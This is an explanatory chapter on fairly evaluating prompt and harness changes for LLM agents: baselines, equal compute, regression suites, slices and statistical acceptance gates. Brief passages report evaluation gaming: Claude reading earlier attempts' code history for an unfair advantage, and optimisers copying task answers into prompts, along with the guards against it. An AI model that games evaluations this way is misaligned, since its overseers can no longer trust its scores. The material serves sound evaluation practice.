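Comparing a new prompt with a score from an old log mixes the effect of the edit with the effects of everything else that has changed since. Suppose the original prompt solved 70 tickets in March but would solve 75 today because the model has been updated. A new prompt that solves 74 looks four tickets better, but it solves one fewer than the original would now. Running both versions now, on the same tickets and under the same conditions, removes this error. Alternating between them also helps, since Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, though they didn't measure the effect formally.

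Scores vary between runs even when the prompt and program stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of software repairs. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. At temperature 0, which removes most deliberate randomness, the standard deviation was still above 1.5 points.

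Both versions should therefore run equally often. If one run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the candidate and the baseline get $a$ and $b$ independent runs, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, three runs of the candidate and one of the baseline give a standard error of 1.73 points for the difference between their mean scores. Two runs of each reduce it to 1.50 with the same total number of runs, and three of each reduce it to 1.22. If a single stored baseline score is low by chance, every candidate later compared with it will look better than it is.

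Drupal's optimiser runs each side three times by default, for this reason. It compares them only on questions for which it has a score from every run, so that a provider's outage doesn't count as a wrong answer for one side. It then requires the candidate to win by more than 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 5. (How large a gain has to be before it is convincing is a matter for statistical tests.)

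Mao and colleagues' optimiser stores the scores of each accepted prompt and compares the next edit with them. This avoids running the accepted prompt again, but if that prompt passed by luck, the next candidate has to beat an inflated score.

### When to set a new baseline

A baseline that never changes eventually becomes too easy to beat, so it should be replaced occasionally, but replacing it after every accepted edit would amount to comparing with the incumbent. A useful policy from Feng and colleagues allows an update to be approved for use if it is within the margin, but makes it the new baseline only if it is shown to be better than the old one. Small losses can then lower the baseline only if a test result is wrong. For the support assistant, the company might keep the 70% prompt as its baseline through a dozen minor edits and replace it once a version has reliably reached 80%.

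A change in conditions also calls for a new baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents, treats the old baseline as invalid once the model version changes, and would suspend the agent until someone had built and validated a new one. A company can't always postpone switching models, because providers retire old ones. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September.

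The company should rerun the old prompt with the new model before replacing the prompt. If the score rises from 70 to 76, those six points come from the model. Without that run, the company could credit them to the next prompt edit. The same applies when the company changes its grader or its tickets. It can compare scores from before and after the change only if it has run at least one version under both sets of conditions.

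### Giving both sides the same compute

A comparison can keep the model, tasks and grader fixed and still be unfair if one side gets more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to studies of *harness evolution*, in which software repeatedly revises an agent's harness using the results of earlier runs. Those studies hadn't compared harness evolution with giving the original agent more attempts at each task. They also reported final results on the same tasks they had used to search for better harnesses.

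Wang and colleagues tested both points on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method started with the same simple harness and had five attempts per task. In one setting, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, it could see whether each attempt passed the task's unit tests, which are programs that check the result. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across the three models.

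| Method | How it uses five attempts per task | Without unit tests | With unit tests, solved in any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | One attempt only | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | Each attempt builds on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | Revises one shared harness between rounds | 67.4 | 79.0 |
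| Harness scaling | Revises a separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%, which suggests that an agent's opinion of its own work is a poor guide for revising a harness. With unit tests, evolution looks much better than the original harness, but not when the original also gets five attempts. When Wang and colleagues scored harness evolution by single attempts, it solved 69.7%, only about two points more than the original, so most of the apparent gain came from trying more often.

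One fair objection to this comparison is that a modest gain from a reusable harness could be worth more than a large gain from repeated attempts. A company pays for harness evolution once and can then use the new harness on thousands of tasks, but it has to pay for five attempts on every new task. Many real tasks also have no unit tests to identify the successful attempt.

That argument only works if the new harness helps on new tasks. Wang and colleagues checked this by splitting the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The average stayed at 63.2%. Doubling the number of rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 left it 0.3 points below its score with the original harness.

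The result is good evidence against a large gain, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. With 34 tasks and two runs, one extra success raises the score by about 1.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini with the unchanged harness averaged 59.4% in one of the earlier experiments and 56.9% in the other. Wang and colleagues also tested only one evolution method, with its search for ready-made harnesses elsewhere turned off.

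Other methods have done better on new tasks. *HarnessBank* (2026) reports six statistically significant gains on tasks its optimiser had never seen, using one final comparison for each. When the original and evolved harnesses both had three attempts, the evolved one still solved more tasks in all six cases. Extra attempts can't explain that difference, so the zero average on Terminal-Bench doesn't hold for harness evolution in general.

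Wang and colleagues themselves found large gains in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover, and it scores agents on how many levels they complete and how few actions they need compared with people. Letting the agent revise its harness while playing, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game, raised the average score across 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. On five games and simulations from another benchmark, EdgeBench, agents had 12 hours with or without harness revision, and revision raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

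The most useful additions on ARC-AGI-3 were small programs that the agents wrote. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols. It completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could revise only its notes. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols and finished all six levels in 256 actions. Such games give frequent feedback and leave room for a better method, while many of the remaining failures on Terminal-Bench may come from the model itself. But each harness was adapted to the game on which it was scored, so these gains don't show that it would help in another game.

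For the support assistant, equal compute mainly means equal cost per ticket. If a candidate drafts three replies and sends the best, the company should let the incumbent do the same. Otherwise, a gain from 70 to 74 may come only from the extra drafts. It also matters how compute is measured. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison limited actions in the game but didn't count the use of self-written tools, which Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 130 times per game. A company that pays by the token would have to match tokens as well.

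## How do past tasks become a regression test?

Equal conditions and compute make two total scores comparable, but a score of 74 against 70 doesn't show which tickets the new prompt broke. To find those, a company needs a *regression suite*, a collection of past tasks that it maintains and runs on every revision.

Regression testing comes from ordinary software. Suppose a shop's checkout code adds 20% tax to a price. A developer writes a test that enters a price of 50 and checks that the total is 60. When a customer reports that the shop taxed her gift card twice, the developer fixes the bug and adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. All the tests then run whenever anyone changes the code. A single failure stops the change, because the same input should always give the same output and only one output is right.

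Neither condition holds for a language-model program. If an assistant solves each of 50 tickets 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it will pass the whole suite only about 60% of the time, even if nobody changes the prompt. There are also many good ways to tell a customer the last day for returning a coat, so a test can't simply compare the reply with a stored one.

In an early study of the problem, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. They treated each of the ten pairs of versions as a possible update, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. The same update could help one prompt and hurt another. On 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform, moving from the March to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered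 the accuracy of a short instruction from 76.7% to 67.1%, but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% when the instruction included two worked examples.

Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy rose, the new model nearly always mislabelled at least one comment that the old one had labelled correctly. When Ma, Yang and Kästner ran the same comment 20 times with some randomness, the model gave the same label every time in 63.8% of the regressions, so these weren't mostly borderline comments.

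They concluded that a developer can't treat every answer as a separate pass-or-fail test, because too many would fail after any update. They also concluded that overall accuracy is too coarse to show what went wrong. They proposed testing groups of similar tasks, recording the versions of both prompt and model, and allowing for variation between runs.

### Building the suite

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures instead of waiting until they have hundreds. Early changes tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. Good sources of tasks are the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks developers do by hand before a release.

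A test suite built only from past failures is lopsided. If every delivery ticket in it is one where the assistant should have looked up the parcel and didn't, a prompt that looks up a parcel in every conversation will pass. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude, and had to include both questions that need a search, like the weather, and questions that don't, like who founded Apple.

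The support company should therefore add a random sample of ordinary tickets and label them separately from the past failures. Only the random sample resembles what customers send, so only its score estimates how many customers the assistant serves well.

After launch, every new failure can become another task. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends that the team responsible for a production incident write a test for it and keep that test in the suite. The suite runs on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions or skills. If the pass rate drops, the change goes to a reviewer.

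*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a similar frozen suite for fields such as healthcare and clinical research. The suite would run after a change to the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents, and after a major update to the documents. It would also include deliberate attacks. If a tester found a message that made the assistant reveal private data, for example, that message would become a permanent test. Zhou bases the proposal on earlier research and experience with one clinical research product.

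Each task needs a check that any acceptable answer would pass. For the support assistant, the checks might look like this:

| Past ticket | What went wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a cancelled order | The assistant promised a refund but never issued it | The payment record shows one refund of the right amount |
| Return deadline for a coat | It counted from the order date instead of the delivery date | The reply gives the right date and no other deadline |
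| Late parcel | It guessed when the parcel would arrive | Any date in the reply matches the tracking record |
| Closing a late husband's account | It asked for the husband's own signature | The account closes, but only after a death certificate arrives |

The last check covers the procedure but not the tone.

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts working separately would give the same verdict. It also recommends storing a *reference solution*, a known answer that passes every check, to prove that the task is solvable. Faulty checks can badly distort a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After a researcher corrected such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

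Checks on the exact steps an agent takes cause similar trouble, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's author didn't think of. Checking the result is usually better.

Real tickets contain names, addresses and order numbers. The company should replace each with an invented one in the same format, and use the same replacement everywhere, so that the order number in a message still matches the one in the test database. Invented details can also serve as a test if, as Zhou suggests, the company plants them in the documents the assistant searches and flags any reply that reveals one where it shouldn't.

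The company should also remove duplicates before it divides the tickets into sets. If a courier strike produced 30 nearly identical tickets in a week, keeping all of them would count one event 30 times. Copies do more damage when they end up in different sets, because an optimiser with access to one copy can then get credit for solving the other.

The optimiser may read only the tickets in the feedback set. Once it has used a failed ticket to write a fix, success on that ticket is weak evidence of success on new ones, but rerunning it can still show whether a later edit has undone the fix.

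An optimiser can copy answers from the tasks it has read into the prompt. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a model judge that checks each proposed edit for failed questions and their answers. It also rejects edits that add more than five worked examples to a file. Removing both checks lowered test accuracy from 86.9% to 80.1% on a set of questions about telecom networks, but the comparison covered only that benchmark and one model.

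The suite needs version control like any other code. Each result should include the versions of the tasks, checks, prompt and model that produced it. Every attempt should start from a clean copy of the test environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier attempts.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Anthropic distinguishes regression tests from capability tests. An agent should pass nearly 100% of its regression tests, so any drop suggests that something has broken. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate, which leaves room to measure progress. Once the agent has learned to solve a capability task, that task can become a regression test. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs a separate suite for each type of test.

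The support assistant solved 70 tickets, but it may have solved some of them by luck. Before adding them to the regression suite, the company could run each one ten times and keep only those that pass every time. The rest would join the 30 unsolved tickets in the harder set.

Even reliable tickets fail sometimes, so the company needs a rule for deciding when one is broken. If it blocked a change after any single failure, 50 tickets that each succeed 99% of the time would produce a false alarm about 40% of the time. Running each ticket three times and counting it as broken only if it fails at least twice would cut that to about 1.5%. But if an edit lowered one ticket's success rate from 99% to 70%, the company would detect the drop only about 22% of the time. More runs would reduce both false alarms and missed drops, but would cost more.

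### What an average hides

Suppose the candidate that solved 74 tickets did so like this:

| Type of ticket | Tickets | Solved by current prompt | Solved by candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Return dates | 30 | 22 | 24 |
| Deliveries | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Customs | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 74 |

A *slice* is a group of similar tasks, such as the customs tickets. The overall score is the average of the slice scores, weighted by size:

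$$\hat{s}(c)=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{s}_g(c)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of tickets in slice $g$, and $\hat{s}_g(c)$ is the share of them that version $c$ solves. Customs tickets make up a tenth of the total, so a fall from 70% to 30% costs only four points overall, and the eight extra tickets solved elsewhere more than make up for it. A gate can prevent this by requiring an overall gain and also limiting the loss in each slice:

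$$\hat{s}_g(c')\ge \hat{s}_g(c)-\delta_g\quad\text{for every slice } g$$

The margin $\delta_g$ can't be very small when the slice is small. With ten customs tickets, a single failure lowers the score by ten points.

Average accuracy was especially misleading on the toxicity data of Ma, Yang and Kästner, where only 41 of the 1,000 Civil Comments were toxic. A program that called every comment non-toxic would have been right 95.9% of the time, more often than any of the study's 20 combinations of model and prompt, but it would have caught none of the toxic comments.

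Their other dataset had 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic, but these accounted for 90% of the regressions. Discussions that attacked someone's code made up 21.6% of the toxic group but 33.3% of its regressions. This second comparison involves only 16 discussions, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

These slices were available because earlier researchers had labelled the discussions by hand. Most companies have fewer labels, and later tools try to find slices without them. In *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a language model describes how the outputs of two models differ. A second model then marks the outputs that fit each description, and the developer can save a group of outputs as a slice. The tool also lets developers ignore score differences below a chosen size.

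Twelve people experienced with prompts tried RETAIN. In 15-minute sessions, they found 165 errors with it and 86 with a spreadsheet. In another task, they had to adapt a prompt written for GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3 8B. Those using RETAIN tried 4.55 prompt edits on average, compared with 2.6 for those using an ordinary coding notebook. The study was small, and Dixit and colleagues had planted the errors in the first task. In a separate test on artificial data, the tool marked only 38% of the outputs that contained a given error, so a developer who relied on its markings would underestimate how common the error was.

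### Slices from an agent's behaviour

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, build slices from the way an agent works. Their suite is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, each with tests that a repair must pass. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the old version of the agent on all 500 issues and reduce each log to ten numbers, such as the share of steps spent on testing.
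2. Use a genetic algorithm to divide the issues into slices of about 5 to 19. It favours slices in which the logs look alike and the old agent either solved nearly everything or failed nearly everything.
3. After a change, run the new version on one to four issues from each slice.
4. Use the results to rank the slices by how likely they are to have regressed, so that developers can examine the top of the list first.

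Muse and colleagues tested this on two changes of model and on two prompt changes from the agent's real development history. One prompt change reworded the instructions for submitting a repair, and the share of issues solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, with 28 of 52 slices getting worse. The other replaced a strict text format for commands with tool calls. It raised the share solved from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of 60 slices still got worse.

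Some of those 12 may be due to chance. Muse and colleagues counted any increase in failures as a regression, and a slice could have as few as five issues. The method also tends to create slices in which the old agent solved everything, and these can only stay level or get worse. If an agent solves each of five issues 95% of the time, a fresh run has about a 23% chance of failing at least one, even if the agent hasn't changed. A second run of the old version would show how many slices appear to regress without any edit.

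CASPER's ranking helped developers find regressed slices sooner. Muse and colleagues scored each ranking by how many regressed slices a developer would find while working down the list. CASPER scored 27% to 49% higher than a random order on the prompt changes and 8% to 46% higher on the model changes. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 12 versions of the method for each case.

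For a suite of 100 short support tickets, running them all is simpler. CASPER is more useful when each task takes an agent many steps and a full run is expensive.

### Replaying earlier tasks

An optimiser that learns from one batch of tasks at a time can undo what it learned from earlier ones. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues make each candidate repeat the two previous batches. If $B_j$ is the current batch, their rule is

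$$\text{accept } c' \iff \hat{s}_{B_j}(c')\ge \hat{s}_{B_j}(c)\ \text{ and }\ \hat{s}_{B_l}(c)-\hat{s}_{B_l}(c')\le 0.025\ \text{ for } l=j-1,\,j-2$$

Each batch has 40 tasks, so the tolerance of 0.025 equals one task. A candidate can tie on the current batch, do one task worse on each of the other two, and still pass.

The rule limits only the net loss in each batch, so an edit that breaks ten old tasks and repairs nine others would also pass. Small losses can build up over many edits, and the optimiser doesn't replay anything older than two batches. After each full pass through the training tasks, the optimiser scores all the accepted versions on a separate validation set and keeps the best. This catches a general decline but can miss one limited to a small subset of tasks.

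The full method raised accuracy on the telecom questions from 43.4% to 86.9%. GEPA, the best competing optimiser on those questions, reached 65.3%. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of removing several other parts of the method, but not the replay, so the replay's share of the gain is unknown.

### How a suite goes out of date

If the support company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, every stored return date becomes wrong, so an assistant that follows the new policy will fail and one that still quotes the old policy will pass. Running the suite after each policy update will reveal the problem, but someone still has to work out whether the reply or the stored answer is wrong.

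Sometimes an unexpected answer is better than the stored one. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's author had planned for. People therefore need to read the full records of some failed attempts. Anthropic also advises suspecting the task when a strong model fails it in all of many attempts, because the task is usually broken.

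Customers' requests change as well. If the company starts selling furniture, its old tickets won't include questions such as whether two people can carry a sofa up the stairs. A new random sample of tickets every few months would keep the suite closer to current requests. Zhou notes that collections of attack prompts also become outdated and need new examples.

A harder set stops being useful for measuring progress once every version passes it. Even before that, the few tasks still unsolved may be so difficult that a large improvement barely changes the score. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests didn't include the longer tasks on which the model had improved, so Qodo built new tests that did. A regression suite is still worth keeping after a perfect score, since the next edit may break something.

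Repeated use can also make a suite less reliable as a test, as prompts become adapted to its particular tasks. The company should record why it removes any task, because dropping failed tickets would raise the score without helping customers.

Someone has to be responsible for this upkeep. At Anthropic, it worked best to have a dedicated team look after the shared testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks.

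### How often developers test prompt changes

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Only 21.9% of the developers' notes on these changes mentioned the prompt, and most of those contained little more than "Update prompts". Some changes made a prompt contradict itself. For example, developers added "Keep it short!" to a prompt that already called for chapters of a meaningful length.

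The researchers then tried to check whether documented changes had the intended effect. Only 7 of the projects had test cases or example inputs they could use. Some developers may have tested their changes without publishing the tests, and some prompts depended on databases or user input that the researchers couldn't reconstruct. Still, in most of the 101 projects, an outsider had no practical way to rerun a test after changing the prompt.

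Companies with agents in use often lack such tests too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had no set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that the study included 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, and cites a finding that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

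In a survey of 27 companies with AI products, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 19 left testing to developers as a side task and 7 had no explicit criteria for success. Seventeen had little confidence that model updates improved their products. The sample is small, but the answers fit the other evidence.

Where tests exist, they tend to cover simple cases. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. Most had controls on risky actions, such as asking a person for approval, and their tests mainly checked basic functions. Tests for unusual inputs, deliberate attacks or failures partway through a series of tool calls were rare. For example, a support assistant might have a test that confirms the refund tool works, but none for the order database going down partway through a refund.

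## How large must a measured gain be before a change is accepted?

The support assistant's new prompt solved 74 of the 100 tickets, and the current prompt solved 70. Suppose the new prompt solved nine tickets that the current one failed, but failed five that the current one solved. The greedy rule accepts the new prompt because it solved more tickets overall. But the assistant's output varies from run to run and the 100 tickets are only a sample, so an edit that makes no real difference could also solve four more tickets.

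The 14 tickets on which exactly one of the two versions succeeded are called *discordant pairs*. A discordant pair is a *win* if the candidate succeeded and a *loss* if the current version did. On the other 86 tickets, both versions succeeded or both failed, so those tickets favour neither version.

### Testing wins against losses

If the candidate is no better than the current prompt, a discordant ticket is no more likely to be a win than a loss. The one-sided exact McNemar test (the *exact test* from here on) calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least as many wins. With $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses, this probability is

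$$p=\sum_{k=w}^{w+\ell}\binom{w+\ell}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{w+\ell}$$

For nine wins and five losses, $p$ is 0.21, so an edit with no real effect would do at least this well about one time in five. Researchers usually want $p$ below 0.05. With 14 discordant tickets, reaching that threshold takes 11 wins and 3 losses, which would put the new prompt's score at 78.

The same four-point gain can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many tickets changed hands:

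| Wins | Losses | $p$ | Standard error of the gain | Tickets needed to detect a true 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 2.0 points | 150 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.21 | 3.7 points | 535 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.27 | 4.9 points | 920 |
| 30 | 26 | 0.34 | 7.5 points | 2,160 |

Even four wins without a loss just miss the usual threshold, while five would pass.

The standard error is the typical size of the error in the measured gain. On $n$ tickets, it is

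$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{w+\ell-\frac{(w-\ell)^2}{n}}$$

If the company had run the two prompts on separate samples of 100 tickets, the standard error would have been 6.3 points, because one sample might have been easier than the other. Running both prompts on the same tickets removes that source of error.

The last column of the table comes from a formula for planning a test. If $d$ is the share of tickets that are discordant and $\Delta$ is the true gain, the company needs about

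$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

tickets. The 1.645 limits the chance of accepting a useless edit to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of accepting an edit with a true gain of $\Delta$. (The approximation runs a little low when very few tickets are discordant.) With separate samples, each prompt would need about 1,555 tickets instead of 535. Small gains are expensive to confirm, since detecting a 2-point gain takes roughly four times as many tickets as detecting a 4-point gain.

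With only 100 tickets, both rules make many mistakes. If the new prompt really wins 9% of tickets and loses 5%, the greedy rule accepts it about 83% of the time and the exact test about 20% of the time. If it wins 7% and loses 7%, the greedy rule accepts it about 45% of the time and the exact test less than 5% of the time.

These calculations treat the tickets as independent, so duplicates make the evidence look stronger than it is. The calculations also count run-to-run variation as part of the disagreement between prompts. Running each ticket several times reduces this variation, but it doesn't make up for having too few tickets.

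### Giving losses more weight

The exact test gives a repaired ticket and a broken one the same weight. The company may not, because a customer whose refunds used to go through has more reason to complain than one whose problem the assistant could never solve. The gate in *SAGE* counts each loss as $\lambda$ wins, where $\lambda$ is at least 1. It accepts an edit only if all three of these conditions hold:

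1. The weighted gain, $w-\lambda\ell$, is positive.
2. An exact test shows that the share of wins among discordant tasks is above the break-even level.
3. The edit breaks no more than a fraction $\tau$ of the tasks that the current version solves.

The break-even share is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If a loss costs as much as two wins, the edit is worth having only if wins make up more than two thirds of the discordant tasks. The test in the second condition is

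$$p_\lambda=\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\left(w+\ell,\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)\ge w\right]<\alpha$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(m,q)$ is the number of wins in $m$ discordant tasks if each is a win with probability $q$, and $\alpha$ is the significance level, such as 0.05. With $\lambda=1$, this is the ordinary exact test.

With $\lambda=2$, the edit with nine wins and five losses fails the first condition because its weighted gain is $9-10=-1$. An edit with four wins and no losses passes that condition, but its $p_\lambda$ of 0.20 is too high to pass at the 5% level. An edit with no losses would need eight wins. The gate abstains on both edits, which means that the current version stays in place but the edit isn't judged to be bad. The gate also abstains when there are no discordant tasks, since $p_\lambda$ is then 1.

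The formula printed in *SAGE* has $>w$ where the one above has $\ge w$, so it leaves out the probability of exactly $w$ wins. Taken literally, it would accept an edit with one win and no losses, because one task can't produce more than one win and the p-value would be 0. This is probably a misprint, since the paper also describes the test as McNemar's when $\lambda=1$ and gives $p_\lambda$ as 1 when no tasks are discordant. If the experiments used the printed formula, their gate was much looser than the text describes.

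Those experiments replaced the greedy gate in SkillOpt, the optimiser that edits agents' skills, and kept the proposing model and the number of proposals the same. They tested four models on each of five benchmarks, 20 settings in all. The new gate lowered the regression rate, the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks, in 19 settings and left it unchanged in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions, the rate fell from 36.5% to 0% and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. The final score was higher with the new gate in all 20 settings, by an average of 8.73 points.

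Most of that advantage remains without the significance test, since a version of the gate that omits it still scored 6.20 points above SkillOpt on average. Counting wins and losses can't by itself explain those 6.20 points, because with equal weights an edit has more wins than losses exactly when its score goes up. The improvement must therefore come from the extra weight on losses, the cap on broken tasks, or both.

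It's hard to tell what the gate did in these runs. The paper doesn't report how many edits either gate accepted, the values of $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\tau$, or the scores of the starting skills, and it doesn't mention repeated runs. A gate that accepts almost no edits will automatically have a low regression rate. Without the starting scores, it's unclear whether the 8.73 points came from better edits or just fewer harmful ones. An advantage in 20 settings out of 20 is unlikely to be luck, but luck could account for much of the gain in any one setting.

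### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

The exact test assumes that the company chooses the number of tickets in advance and looks at the result once. Stopping early when the candidate is clearly ahead would require fewer tickets, but each extra look gives a useless edit another chance to pass. If the company checks after every discordant ticket and accepts as soon as $p$ falls below 0.05, a useless edit has about an 8% chance of passing within the first 14 discordant tickets, and the chance keeps rising after that.

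PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn built, allows continuous checking. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at each discordant task. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so after $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses it has

$$E=1.5^{\,w}\times 0.5^{\,\ell}$$

PACE accepts the candidate as soon as $E$ reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first. Tasks that both versions solve or both fail don't change the wealth.

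The threshold of 20 corresponds to a 5% error rate. If wins and losses are equally likely, the game is fair, and a player's average wealth stays at 1 whatever stopping rule the player uses. If a useless candidate reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a player who always stopped there would finish with an average above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit holds however often the company looks at the results.

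Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight is the fewest that can pass. It takes about 1.7 extra wins to offset each loss. The edit with nine wins and five losses finishes at only 1.2, and would need 16 wins to pass with that many losses. The exact test needs only five straight wins. PACE requires stronger evidence because it allows testing to stop at any time.

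ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gate used 40 problems, and an audit used 120 others. In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Model size | Gate | Accepted edits per run | Accepted edits with no real gain | Gain in accuracy |
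|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

With the larger model, the greedy rule sometimes accepted a later edit that undid much of the improvement. Its gains had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs, compared with 4 for PACE. PACE often stopped early, so it needed about 18% fewer problem evaluations than the greedy rule. A paired test with a fixed number of problems accepted the same edits as PACE and had the same gains. The benefit over greedy acceptance therefore came from requiring stronger evidence, and the betting rule mainly saved evaluations.

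A second experiment started from an ordinary prompt with no large improvement available and added randomness to the models' answers. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the audit found no real gain in 72% to 100% of them. These edits lowered the accuracy of the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) by 4.9 points. PACE accepted one edit in three runs for each of the two smaller models and none for the largest. ZayxShawn found a similar pattern on another set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

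These experiments are good evidence that the greedy rule accepts edits whose measured gains are only noise. They are weaker evidence about ordinary improvements, because few real edits raise accuracy by 57 points. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal raised accuracy by about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained all 18, although 17% of the edits the greedy rule accepted were harmful.

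PACE's guarantee covers one decision at a time. If an optimiser submits 100 useless edits, the gate may accept up to five on average. If the company tests four candidates at a time, the chance of accepting at least one useless edit could be as high as 19%. The guarantee also assumes that the candidate was fixed before the test, so it doesn't cover an optimiser's adaptation to tasks it has used many times.

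### An error limit for a whole run

One response is to limit the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a sequential paired test that gives each successive edit a smaller share of a fixed error budget, because the number of edits has no limit. If a company started with a budget of 5% and each edit used half of what was left, the tenth edit would need 15 wins without a loss to pass the exact test.

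Gao and colleagues use a less demanding criterion, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than their predecessors. One mistake among ten acceptances therefore matters less than one among two. Their gate, TRUST, uses a betting test like PACE's, but the wealth a candidate needs changes from round to round. Each test uses up some of the error budget, and each accepted update makes further tests easier to pass. Before each test, a language model reads the proposed change and the results so far, and gives promising candidates a larger share of the budget. Because the share is set before the test, a poor judgement can waste some of the budget but can't break the error limit.

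They compared TRUST with four other gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Each run had 30 rounds, and they repeated it five times for each of two models. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

| Gate | Final gain on test tasks | Improving candidates accepted | Accepted updates that were not improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 51% | 46% |
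| PACE | 22.4 points | 8% | 1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 14% | 3% |
| Limit on any error, first version | 2.8 points | 0.6% | 0% |
| Limit on any error, second version | 0 points | 0% | 0% |

The two gates that limited the chance of making any error accepted only three updates in total across all runs. PACE accepted few of the improving candidates, yet it finished close to the greedy rule. It probably missed mostly smaller gains, since the largest ones are the easiest to confirm.

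TRUST's lead over the greedy rule is modest, and the greedy rule had the higher final gain in two of the six combinations. TRUST's formal guarantee is also looser than its results suggest, because Gao and colleagues set its error budget at 30% and counted an update as unacceptable only if it lost at least 10 points. The support company couldn't rely on such a guarantee to catch a candidate that solves 65 tickets instead of 70.

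### Setting the threshold from past edits

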